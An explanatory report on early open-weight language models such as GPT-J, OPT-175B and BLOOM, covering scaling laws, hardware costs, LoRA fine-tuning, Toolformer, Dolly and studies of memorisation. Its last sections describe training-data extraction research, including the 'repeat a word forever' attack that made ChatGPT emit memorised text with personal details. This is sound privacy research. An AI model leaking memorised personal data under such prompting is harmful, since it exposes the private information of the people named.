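| December 2021 | Fairseq 13B (Meta) | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 |
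| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 5.7 × 10^22 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B (on request) | 175 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The largest announced closed model had 65 times as many parameters as the largest open one at the start of this period and three times as many at the end. The ratio in training compute fell less, from about 45 to about 6, partly because Google trained PaLM on about twice as many tokens as BigScience used for BLOOM. The actual gap in early 2021 was wider, because DeepMind had finished Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, in December 2020 but did not announce it for a year.

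### Why equal size did not mean equal ability

By July 2022 anyone could download a model larger than GPT-3, but parameter count had become a poor guide to quality. In March, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) had found that developers were making their models too big and training them on too little text.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find the best way to spend a given amount of compute. In one set of experiments they fixed the budget and varied the size of the model, so that a smaller model saw more tokens. The smallest models did poorly because they had too few parameters, and the largest because they had seen too little text. The best size lay in between. The researchers repeated this for nine budgets to see how the best size changed. They also fitted a formula to their results:

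prediction error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. A developer who only adds parameters soon gains little, because the third term doesn't change.

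All of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods gave nearly the same answer, that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the difference mainly to the learning rate. Developers lower this rate gradually during training, and a model does best if the rate reaches its lowest value as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long learning-rate schedule for every model and taken some of their measurements partway through, before the rate had fallen fully, which made training on a given amount of text look less effective than it was.

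DeepMind tested the finding by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla, at 70 billion parameters, beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests. Its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb.

GPT-3 and OPT-175B had seen fewer than two tokens per parameter and BLOOM about two. For OPT-175B's compute, the rule recommends a much smaller model:

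6 × N × 20N = 3.15 × 10^23, so N ≈ 51 billion parameters, trained on about 1 trillion tokens

The result came too late for Meta. BigScience was already training BLOOM and could only extend the run by 25 billion tokens, for which it had to reuse text. EleutherAI's models, by contrast, had seen plenty of text for their size, about 24 tokens per parameter for GPT-NeoX-20B and 66 for GPT-J. In the computer-programming test HumanEval, BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems on the first attempt and GPT-NeoX-20B, a ninth of its size, 15.4%. (BLOOM did pull ahead when each model had 100 attempts at every problem, with 55% against 41%.)

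The rule of 20 accounts only for the compute used in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers now often train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. GPT-J was already such a model in 2021, though its developers had not planned it.

In November 2022, Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) made a broader comparison of open and closed models. It tested 30 models under the same conditions. Ten were open, 17 were available only through their owners' services and 3 were entirely private. Until then, developers had mostly tested their own models in their own way. HELM used 16 main kinds of task and measured accuracy and six other qualities, including fairness, toxicity and robustness to small changes in the question.

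Le Scao and colleagues report that, in the HELM results, BLOOM was roughly as accurate as the original GPT-3 and less accurate than OPT-175B. Both BLOOM and the original GPT-3 trailed newer closed models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, including an Anthropic model with only 52 billion parameters. The open models of 2022 had caught up with the GPT-3 of 2020, but OpenAI's customers were by then using better models. The tasks were all in English, which put BLOOM at a disadvantage because most of its training text was in other languages. BLOOM did better on fairness, where it was among the best models in the evaluation.

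OpenAI had improved GPT-3 by fine-tuning it to follow instructions. OPT-175B had no such training, and Zhang and colleagues found that it tended to respond to a direct instruction by writing a dialogue that began with the instruction. BigScience fine-tuned BLOOM on a collection of tasks with written instructions and called the result BLOOMZ. BLOOM had scored little better than guessing on several tests of inference and sentence completion in many languages, and BLOOMZ did far better. The improvement levelled off after 1 to 6 billion tokens of fine-tuning, less than 2% of the number used in BLOOM's pretraining. People who had the weights and machines that could hold the model could therefore close part of the gap with OpenAI's instruction-tuned model themselves.

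### The hardware needed to run them

A model runs quickly only if all its weights fit in the memory of the GPUs. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight:

175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 GB

The largest A100 holds 80 GB, so the weights of OPT-175B or BLOOM take at least five cards, and the program also needs memory for its intermediate results. BigScience used 16 GPUs to offer BLOOM as an online service. GPT-NeoX-20B takes 40 GB, which fits on one professional card or two of the best gaming cards of 2022, and GPT-J takes 12 GB.

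Fine-tuning needs much more memory than running the model. The usual method stores a correction for each weight, at two bytes, and two running averages of past corrections, which Meta kept at four bytes each. With the two-byte weight itself, that makes 12 bytes per parameter, or 2.1 TB for OPT-175B, which would fill 27 A100s. A model of 51 billion parameters, the size the Chinchilla rule gives for the same training compute, could run on two A100s and be fine-tuned on eight.

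Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study by Ben Cottier, estimated in 2022 that a person could rent the cards to run BLOOM for 24 hours for $240 and generate 150 million words, which would have cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API. But Cottier thought setting this up would take a very good computer science graduate about three months. He estimated that hundreds to thousands of people in the world had the money and skill to run such a model on their own. For everyone else, a smaller model was the practical choice. Even BigScience used versions of BLOOM with 1.7 and 7.1 billion parameters when it built tools for searching and comparing texts.

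### Cottier's estimates of what the releases changed

Cottier studied how GPT-3's abilities had spread to other developers and what publishing weights, code and data had contributed to that spread. The study compares nine models, including GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, and draws on interviews or emails with about 30 experts, roughly half of whom had worked on large language models. Cottier used this evidence to make numerical estimates, mostly by judgement, with ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Cottier acknowledges that many of the study's main conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

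Some of the cost ranges were probably too narrow. Cottier estimated the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million, with a range of $5 million to $33 million. Two years later, Cottier and colleagues estimated about $4 million for the hardware, including experiments. The two estimates measure cost in different ways, but the later one falls below the earlier range.

Cottier estimated that the release of OPT-175B and BLOOM would bring forward progress in models' performance on practical tasks by half a month, with a range of zero to two months. Access to the weights let more people try out prompts and fine-tuning methods. The estimated effect was small because researchers could already do much of this through APIs, and other open models would soon have appeared anyway, as the Chinese model GLM-130B did in August 2022.

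Cottier expected a larger effect on the volume of research, guessing that wide access would at least double the output of relevant work. The guess had no range and covered only quantity. The two estimates are compatible, because researchers can publish many papers on how models behave or work internally without making the models better at their tasks.

Cottier thought the open models hardly helped the leading developers. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI had their own code and better models by the time OPT-175B appeared, two years after GPT-3. Cottier was 90% confident that the code released with the three open models would speed up the leaders' later work by no more than a month. In 2020, Google and DeepMind had lacked the knowledge that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful, and they got it from OpenAI's paper. This is good evidence about late copies of an old model, but it does not apply to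 a developer that publishes the weights of the best model in the world.

The main obstacle for smaller groups was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of experienced staff. Sponsors had more influence on who could build such a model than anything except the publicity about GPT-3. Of the three developers of 2022, only Meta paid for its own chips.

Nobody can check the estimates of speed directly, because there is no record of a 2022 without the releases, but the forecasts are easier to judge. Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers would become more secretive, and they did. In March 2023 OpenAI introduced GPT-4 without revealing its size, training data or compute, and in 2026 the strongest models from OpenAI and Google are still available only through their owners. The change went further than the study's evidence suggested. In all nine cases the developers had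 published the model's design and main training settings, and Cottier saw strong reasons for them to keep doing so, such as attracting researchers who want credit for their work.

Cottier also gave a 70% chance that, for at least five years, some developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately share its work, and named Meta as a candidate. The forecast runs to late 2027 and has held so far, first through Meta's LLaMA models and then mainly through Chinese companies, whose open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones in late 2026. Cottier thought it more likely than not that such releases would largely stop after the five years, either because the leaders would be too far ahead to copy or because the followers would consider publication too dangerous.

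## Adapting GPT-J on small budgets: 8-bit fine-tuning, Toolformer and Dolly

OPT-175B and BLOOM were too large to run at a useful speed on a single gaming GPU, let alone fine-tune. GPT-J was small enough to be worth trying, but in its original form it did not fit on such a GPU either.

### How much memory GPT-J needs

The memory a model takes up depends on how precisely the program stores each number. For GPT-J's 6.05 billion parameters:

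| Use | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights at 32 bits | 4 | 24.2 GB |
| Storing the weights at 16 bits | 2 | 12.1 GB |
| Storing the weights at 8 bits | 1 | 6.1 GB |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with Adam | 16 | 96.9 GB |

The first figure matches the 24.2 GB weights file that EleutherAI offers for download.

*ZeRO* (2019), which proposed ways to spread training memory over many GPUs, gives 16 bytes per weight for Adam, the usual method of adjusting the weights in training. Twelve of them hold the weight, its gradient (which indicates how to change it) and Adam's two running averages, as in Meta's count for OPT-175B. The other four hold a more precise copy of the weight, because a single correction is often too small to change a 16-bit number and would otherwise be lost in rounding.

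Fine-tuning GPT-J at 16 bytes per parameter takes more memory than the 80 GB on the largest A100, even before counting the intermediate results stored during training. A hobbyist would have had to rent several of these cards.

### Fine-tuning on a single gaming card

Developers using the name Hivemind combined three ways of saving memory and published a version of GPT-J that can be fine-tuned with about 11 GB of GPU memory. According to their model card on Hugging Face, it runs on a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card from 2017, or on the free GPUs in Colab, Google's online programming service.

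Hivemind began by storing GPT-J's large weight matrices at 8 bits. Eight bits can distinguish only 256 values, so its program rounds each weight to one of 256 levels, spaced unevenly to suit the weights in each matrix. The program uses the 8-bit numbers only for storage. Just before a multiplication, it converts the weights it needs back to 16 or 32 bits, then discards the converted copy afterwards.

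The rounding did little damage. Hivemind's developers measured how well the model predicted Wikipedia text and could hardly tell the two versions apart. Intel, which made its own 8-bit version, reports that accuracy on LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, fell only from 79.5% to 79.4%. (EleutherAI had measured 69.7% for the original model, so Intel must have run the test differently, but it presumably treated its two versions alike.)

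The program also saves memory on intermediate results. To work out the gradients, it needs the numbers that each layer produced while making the prediction. Normally it keeps all of them. With gradient checkpointing it keeps only one vector per token for each layer and recalculates the rest when it needs them. For a passage of the maximum length, the saved vectors take

2,048 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes × 28 layers ≈ 470 MB

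Hivemind's developers estimated that recalculating adds 30% to training time and that converting the 8-bit weights adds another 1 to 10%.

These two techniques leave the largest item, the gradients and running averages for six billion weights. Hivemind avoided most of it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* in the same month that EleutherAI released GPT-J. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so the program needs no gradients or running averages for them. It trains a small addition to some of the matrices instead. If W is a frozen matrix, the layer uses

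W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Their product has the same dimensions as W but far fewer independent numbers. The narrow dimension is the rank, r. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so at first BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before. Training then changes only A and B.

Suppose someone applies LoRA with rank 8 to two of the 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrices in each of GPT-J's layers. B is then 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096:

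numbers per matrix: 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536

numbers in the whole model: 65,536 × 2 matrices × 28 layers = 3,670,016

That is about 0.06% of the model. At 16 bytes each, these numbers need 59 MB for training, and Hivemind reduced this with a version of Adam that stores its running averages at 8 bits. The frozen weights take 6 GB and the saved vectors about half a gigabyte, which leaves room on an 11 GB card for the temporary copies and recalculated results.

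Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task changes its matrices in only a few independent directions, so LoRA's small addition could be enough. Their experiments support this. On GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 numbers wide, a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried. On GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tests, an older model called RoBERTa averaged 87.2 after LoRA and 86.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of these tasks involve sorting sentences into categories or turning a request into a database query. The results are weaker evidence about teaching a model a large body of new material, for which a low rank might be too restrictive.

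LoRA also made modified models easy to share. The 3.67 million numbers in the example fit in a file of about 7 MB at 16 bits, and anyone who has GPT-J can add them to the model. A user can keep dozens of such files and switch between them without storing another copy of GPT-J. Hugging Face soon added 8-bit loading to its standard software, which made Hivemind's version unnecessary.

### Toolformer: teaching GPT-J to use a calculator

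Researchers with far more money also chose GPT-J. For *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) at Meta and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona trained it to call five other programs while writing: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation program and a question-answering system. For example, when writing that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, the trained model might include a request to the calculator for 400 / 1400. The program running the model pauses it and inserts the answer, 0.29, and the model goes on to write "29%".

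Nobody had to write thousands of such examples by hand. GPT-J produced most of its own training data, in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote a prompt for each tool with a few examples of its use, and had GPT-J add calls to ordinary web pages in the same way. They usually took up to five places in a text where the model gave at least a 5% probability to starting a call, and had it write up to five calls at each place.
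2. They ran all the calls and recorded the results.
3. They kept only the calls whose results helped GPT-J predict the text that followed.
4. They inserted these calls and results into the original pages and fine-tuned GPT-J on them.

The method depends on the filter in the third step. L is GPT-J's average prediction error over the next five tokens, with the nearest counting most. The researchers computed it with the call and its result in front of the text (L⁺), with no call, and with the call but no result. They took the smaller of the last two as L⁻ and kept the call only if

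L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

The threshold τ was 1.0 for most tools, so the result had to make the following tokens about 2.7 times as likely on average. On a page about the Nile, asking the question-answering system for the river's length reduced the error by 2.08 because the next words gave that length. On a medical page that mentioned "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J had generated a call to divide 85 by 23. The answer, 3.70, slightly increased the error, so the filter rejected the call.

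Useful calls to some tools were rare. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, compared with about 61,000 for the search engine.

Schick and colleagues then tested the model without giving it any worked examples. The table compares it with the original GPT-J and the largest GPT-3, which had no tools. All figures are percentages.

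| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Missing facts (SQuAD) | 17.8 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems (MAWPS) | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
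| General knowledge (Natural Questions) | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |

(The TriviaQA scores are higher than those in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper partly because Schick and colleagues accepted the right answer anywhere in the first 20 words.)

With its tools, Toolformer, which has 6 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at completing facts, solving arithmetic problems and answering questions about dates. The date result is the least impressive, because the questions depended on the current date, which GPT-3 had no access to. On the tests of missing facts, Toolformer passed almost every item to the question-answering system, itself a language model trained for such questions, so the fair comparison there is between GPT-3 and two smaller models working together.

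The arithmetic result is more informative about GPT-J. A calculator does the sum, but the model has to work out from the story which sum to do, and it managed this often enough to score almost three times as high as GPT-3 on ASDiv. Even with the tools switched off, it scored twice as high as it had before fine-tuning, probably because the fine-tuning data contained many worked sums. With the calculator, it still got about 60% of the problems wrong. Some of these may have needed more than one calculation, and the researchers allowed only one call per question.

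Toolformer scored lower than GPT-3 on general-knowledge questions. It had to rely mainly on Wikipedia search because Schick and colleagues had turned off its question-answering tool, which would have made the task trivial. They blame the low score on the simple search engine, which often returned the wrong page, and on the model's inability to rephrase a search or look through several results. Toolformer also could not feed the result of one tool into another, because each call in its training data was independent of the others. Small changes in the wording of a question could affect whether it called a tool.

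A researcher could in principle have done much of this through an API that returned token probabilities and offered fine-tuning. But the filter required running the model repeatedly on a very large number of texts, and each run through an API would have cost money and required the owner's permission. With GPT-J's weights, the researchers were limited only by their own hardware. They could also fine-tune another copy of GPT-J on the same web pages without the calls, for comparison. That copy scored about the same as the original on most of the tests, so the extra web text does not explain the gains.

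### Dolly: teaching GPT-J to follow instructions

GPT-J tended to continue a prompt instead of responding to it, but this was easy to change. In March 2023 the data company Databricks announced Dolly, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned to follow instructions. Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hello Dolly* that they used about 50,000 examples of instructions with suitable answers and trained the model for 30 minutes on one machine. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes Databricks as saying that doing the same would cost a hundred dollars.

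The announcement shows both models' responses to the same prompts. When asked for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, the original GPT-J produced a conversation in which one speaker advised against writing love letters to the dead. Dolly wrote a letter, although it included the line "I never wanted to see you again". When asked for five science fiction books, GPT-J began a confession about procrastination, while Dolly gave a numbered list that repeated *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as its second and fourth entries.

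Conover and colleagues emphasised the change in Dolly's behaviour rather than the quality of its writing, and warned that it could make factual errors and give offensive answers. They also suggested that much of the apparent advance in models like ChatGPT might come from instruction data instead of larger or better pretrained models. Their evidence was a handful of examples, which show that a small amount of fine-tuning can change the form of a model's answers, but not that the answers are as accurate or well reasoned as ChatGPT's.

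The training data also depended on a closed model. Databricks had taken it from Alpaca, a Stanford project that had generated its examples with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models. Hugging Face's *Dolly Replication*, the model card of an independent copy, warns that these terms made it unclear whether anyone could use the model commercially. The copy took six hours to train on a workstation with two 48 GB cards. Their combined 96 GB is slightly less than ordinary fine-tuning needs, so the training must have used some memory-saving method.

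Databricks solved the licensing problem within weeks. In his blog post *Free Dolly*, the programmer Simon Willison describes how the company recruited 5,000 employees to help write 15,000 requests and answers for Dolly 2.0 and published them for anyone to use. Databricks based the new version on EleutherAI's 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. A hobbyist without thousands of employees probably could not have replaced OpenAI's data this way.

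### What fine-tuning could not add

Dolly and Toolformer show that tests at release are a poor guide to what people will eventually do with an open-weight model. In June 2021 GPT-J could not reliably follow instructions or do arithmetic. Less than two years later, others had improved it at both, using the same base model and without EleutherAI's help. Open weights also let people fine-tune GPT-J for abuse and crime, as with GPT-4chan and WormGPT, and let Chai train its chatbots to keep users engaged.

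The size of the pretrained model still limited what fine-tuning could achieve. Schick and colleagues repeated their method on four sizes of GPT-2 and found that models with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained almost nothing from most tools, while larger models made better use of them.

Toolformer also did poorly on questions in some languages other than English. One test paired a paragraph in English with a question about it in another language. GPT-J answered 23.9% of the Hindi test's questions correctly when they were in English, but only 1.3% when they were in Hindi. Toolformer had a translation tool that should have closed most of this gap, but it called the tool for only 7.3% of the Hindi questions and scored 1.4%. Fine-tuning also lowered scores in some languages. The Arabic score fell from 8.2% to 3.7%, apparently because the web pages used for fine-tuning differed from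 the text on which EleutherAI had trained GPT-J.

General knowledge was hard to add too. A model learns most of its facts from the hundreds of billions of tokens in pretraining, and 50,000 short answers can add few more. Tools can supply missing facts, but only if the model looks up the right ones. Anyone who wanted to change what GPT-J had learned in pretraining, for example by giving it more Hindi or a different selection of books, would have needed to continue pretraining on a large scale or start again.

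### Who could train a model from scratch

Few universities could train a large language model from scratch. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum on AI, EleutherAI's executive director, Stella Biderman, wrote that no American academic institution had ever trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. Some American academics had worked on such models, but in projects led by EleutherAI or others. Biderman was asking the government to pay for more public computing, so the statement is advocacy, but it is consistent with what the open models of 2022 had required. GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, had occupied 96 A100s for eleven weeks.

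In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions what hardware they could use. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Most used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones, and only 17% had pretrained models of up to a billion parameters. The team recruited respondents through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages are rough.

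They also estimated how long several existing models would take to train on such hardware, by timing a few steps and multiplying. The closest to GPT-J was a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Training it would have taken 170 days on four A100s and 77 days on eight. A machine with eight A100s cost almost $200,000. Eight of the newer H100s would have taken 32 days, about as long as Google's 256-core cluster took to train GPT-J.

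Since then, training has become much cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who trained a model slightly better than GPT-2 in three hours for about $73. Karpathy puts the cost of OpenAI's original 2019 training run at $43,000, which implies the price of matching GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

For GPT-J, the simplest estimate is the cost of repeating the same run on rented hardware. In August 2026 an A100 cost $1.79 an hour on one public rental platform. If the cards sustained 40% of their maximum speed of 312 trillion operations a second:

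1.46 × 10^22 ÷ (0.4 × 3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 1.17 × 10^8 seconds, or 32,500 hours

32,500 hours × $1.79 ≈ $58,000

That is about a quarter of the $220,000 that the run would have cost at the chip speed and price Li assumed in 2020.

Nobody would repeat the run in that form today, because better methods and data get more out of the same computation. The rental price comes from Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, who trained 2-billion-parameter models at Tsinghua University on RTX 5090 gaming cards. Their best model learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule took

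6 × (2 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP

or slightly more than GPT-J. The final run cost $6,900. A shorter one, at $4,400, was enough to match Qwen2-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024.

A modern model the size of Qwen2-1.5B is probably better than GPT-J at code and mathematics, which depend heavily on well-chosen training text. But it has about a quarter of GPT-J's parameters and may store fewer obscure facts, so it is not a direct substitute. Still, about $5,000 is a reasonable estimate for the final training run of a model of roughly GPT-J's quality in 2026. If the cost had fallen from $220,000 at the rate Karpathy found for GPT-2, it would be about $2,300, which is the same order of magnitude.

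A laboratory would need to spend more than that to achieve the same result, because Luo and colleagues count only the GPU time of the final run and leave out data preparation, experiments, failed runs and salaries. Nvidia's licence terms make these cards hard to rent publicly, so they value each card at $0.31 an hour, based on the price of their own machines and electricity spread over five years. They modified Nvidia's software to let the cards exchange data faster, and an investment firm lent them GPUs. Many university groups could afford their budget, but fewer have the skills or a cluster of up to 96 cards.

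*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) gives a broader account of a small team's costs. Its developers spent about $13,900 in computing credits and paid services on two Tamil models, not counting their time, electricity or the machines they already owned. They trained one model from scratch, and it scored close to chance on knowledge tests. They made the other by fine-tuning Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, and it answered everyday questions well more often than the first. The models differ in too many ways to show exactly why, but the developers think Google's pretraining on much more text may be part of the reason.

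## Measuring how much GPT-J memorised of its training data

Researchers could also learn from GPT-J without training anything. Its training text, the Pile, was public, so anyone could check how much of that text the model could reproduce word for word. Such memorisation matters for privacy, because text from the web often includes personal details, and for copyright, because the Pile contained pirated books.

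Researchers had tried to measure memorisation in GPT-2, but OpenAI had not released the model's training data, so the researchers had to search the web by hand for passages the model produced. They confirmed about 600 as memorised. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used the Pile to automate the check.

### Definition and sampling

Carlini and colleagues call a passage extractable if a model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the tokens that come before it in the training data. The model has to pick the most likely token at every step, so the result does not depend on chance. For example, if the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

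In the experiments, a model passed only if it reproduced 50 tokens exactly, which is about 25 words of typical Pile text. In one case, the smallest model passed by copying a conference notice with its typing error, "United Kingdo", while GPT-J failed because it corrected the error.

Testing every passage in the Pile would have taken more than 30 years on one GPU, so Carlini and colleagues tested samples. They used a random sample of 100,000 passages to estimate how much of the whole Pile GPT-J had memorised. Few passages in a random sample have hundreds of copies in the Pile, so they also drew a weighted sample of about 500,000 passages to measure how duplication affects memorisation. For this sample, they grouped passages by length and number of copies and took 1,000 from each group, such as those with 724 to 861 copies.

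They counted the copies with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Sorting puts identical passages next to each other and lets a program find any passage in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search.

They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which the paper lists as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

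### Memorising or predicting well

A model can complete a passage correctly without having memorised it, for example when the passage is a list of consecutive numbers. To see how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on a different collection of web pages. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, completed about 6% of the passages in the weighted sample, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models did hardly better than smaller ones, so larger models' better general prediction does not explain why larger GPT-Neo models reproduced more of the Pile.

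GPT-2 is an imperfect control. It had probably seen some of the Pile's most copied text on other websites, which would make 6% too high an estimate of how much text a model can predict without having memorised it. But even the largest GPT-2 model is smaller than GPT-J, so the comparison cannot show exactly how much GPT-J gained from being a better predictor.

### Size, copies and length of prompt

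Memorisation rose with the size of the model, the number of copies and the length of the prompt. All three relationships were roughly log-linear, which means that multiplying the cause by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the effect. On the weighted sample, a model with ten times as many parameters could reproduce another 19% of the passages. Going from 125 million parameters to 1.25 billion adds 19 percentage points, and so does going from 1.25 billion to 12.5 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters. Starting from the 40% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, this rule gives for GPT-J:

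40 + 19 × log₁₀(6.05 / 1.3) ≈ 53%

Passages with only a few copies were rarely extractable, but the extractable share rose steadily with the number of copies. With 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo reproduced 53.6% of the passages that occurred 100 times. In another set of models that Carlini and colleagues tested, removing duplicates before training reduced the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. Removing duplicates did not help with text copied more than about 100 times, perhaps because the filter missed some near-copies.

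GPT-J also reproduced more of its training data when the prompt was longer. It reproduced 33% of the weighted sample after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450, a rise of about 10 percentage points each time the prompt length doubled. A test with short prompts can therefore miss much of what a model has memorised.

These percentages are high because the weighted sample is full of duplicated text. On the random sample, with 950 tokens of context, GPT-J reproduced the next 50 tokens in 7% of cases, the smallest GPT-Neo in 4% and GPT-2 in 2%. Carlini and colleagues concluded that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from GPT-J but not from GPT-2. Much of that text is probably boilerplate. All four models could continue a standard website cookie notice and the Apache License notice.

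### Extracting text without knowing the training data

An attacker trying to extract private text from a model does not usually have the passage that precedes it in the training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) therefore measured what an attacker could extract without the training data. They call only this text "extractable", and use "discoverable" for what the 2022 paper had called extractable.

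Researchers prompted each model with random five-token fragments of Wikipedia until it had generated a billion tokens. They then searched the output for runs of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in the model's training data. They chose this length after comparing training data with news articles written after it was collected. Apart from quotations, the two shared no runs longer than 25 tokens, and the researchers doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded repetitive strings such as lists of numbers.

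| Model (all trained on the Pile) | Share of output copied | Different 50-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.236% | 444,948 |
| GPT-J | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |

GPT-J copied a slightly smaller share of its output from its training data than GPT-Neo 2.7B did, but it repeated itself less and so produced more distinct memorised sequences. The Pythia model produced more than twice as many as GPT-J, although it is only slightly larger and EleutherAI trained it on the same collection. Size and training text evidently do not determine the result on their own.

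A billion tokens was also too few to show how much GPT-J had memorised. When Nasr and colleagues generated 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million different memorised sequences, about 50 times as many as before. They had tried to predict the total from the smaller sample using the Good-Turing method, which estimates the chance that the next find will be new. In its simplest form, the method uses the share of finds so far that have turned up exactly once. If 1,000 finds include 400 sequences seen only once, about 40% of the next finds should be new. The method predicted at least 3.6 million sequences for GPT-J, a correct lower bound but less than an eighth of the number later found. It became accurate only after about 500 million finds.

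By the end of the experiment, GPT-J had produced nearly a gigabyte of training text. Nasr and colleagues estimated that this text took up about 10% of the model's capacity. They based the estimate on the size of the model's weights, which can be compressed to a few gigabytes without making it noticeably worse.

They also checked how well the two kinds of test agree on passages from the earlier study. Of the 5,010 passages that GPT-J reproduced when prompted with the preceding text, about 36% also turned up in the free sampling. Another 618 turned up only in the free sampling, so prompting with training data finds more memorised passages but misses some.

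### Checking the output of ChatGPT

The same attack hardly worked on ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to answer as an assistant instead of continuing a text. Only 0.02% of its output matched known web text. Nasr and colleagues then found that when asked to repeat a single word such as "poem" forever, ChatGPT eventually began to write other text, some of it copied from its training data. For $200 they extracted more than 10,000 different passages of that data.

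OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers could not check the passages against it. They combined the Pile with three other public collections into 9 TB of text and searched that instead. A long, unusual passage found in both this text and ChatGPT's output almost certainly came from ChatGPT's training data. But a passage missing from this text may still have come from a page the researchers did not have. They searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 on the web, while the automatic search had found only 70.

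The results included personal information about dozens of people, such as an email signature with contact details. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

Prompting ChatGPT with known training text, which had worked well on GPT-J, would have missed most of what it had memorised. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and gave it the beginning of each. It completed 3.5% of them exactly, while a related OpenAI model with less chatbot training completed 75%.

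### What required the Pile and what required the weights

| Step | What it required |
|---|---|
| Choosing prompts from the training text (2022) | The Pile |
| Counting how many copies of a passage the model had seen | The Pile |
| Choosing random prompts (2023) | Neither; the prompts came from Wikipedia |
| Generating text from GPT-J | The weights |
| Checking whether the output was training text | The Pile |
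| Comparing with GPT-2 | GPT-2's weights, and knowing that OpenAI had trained it on other text |

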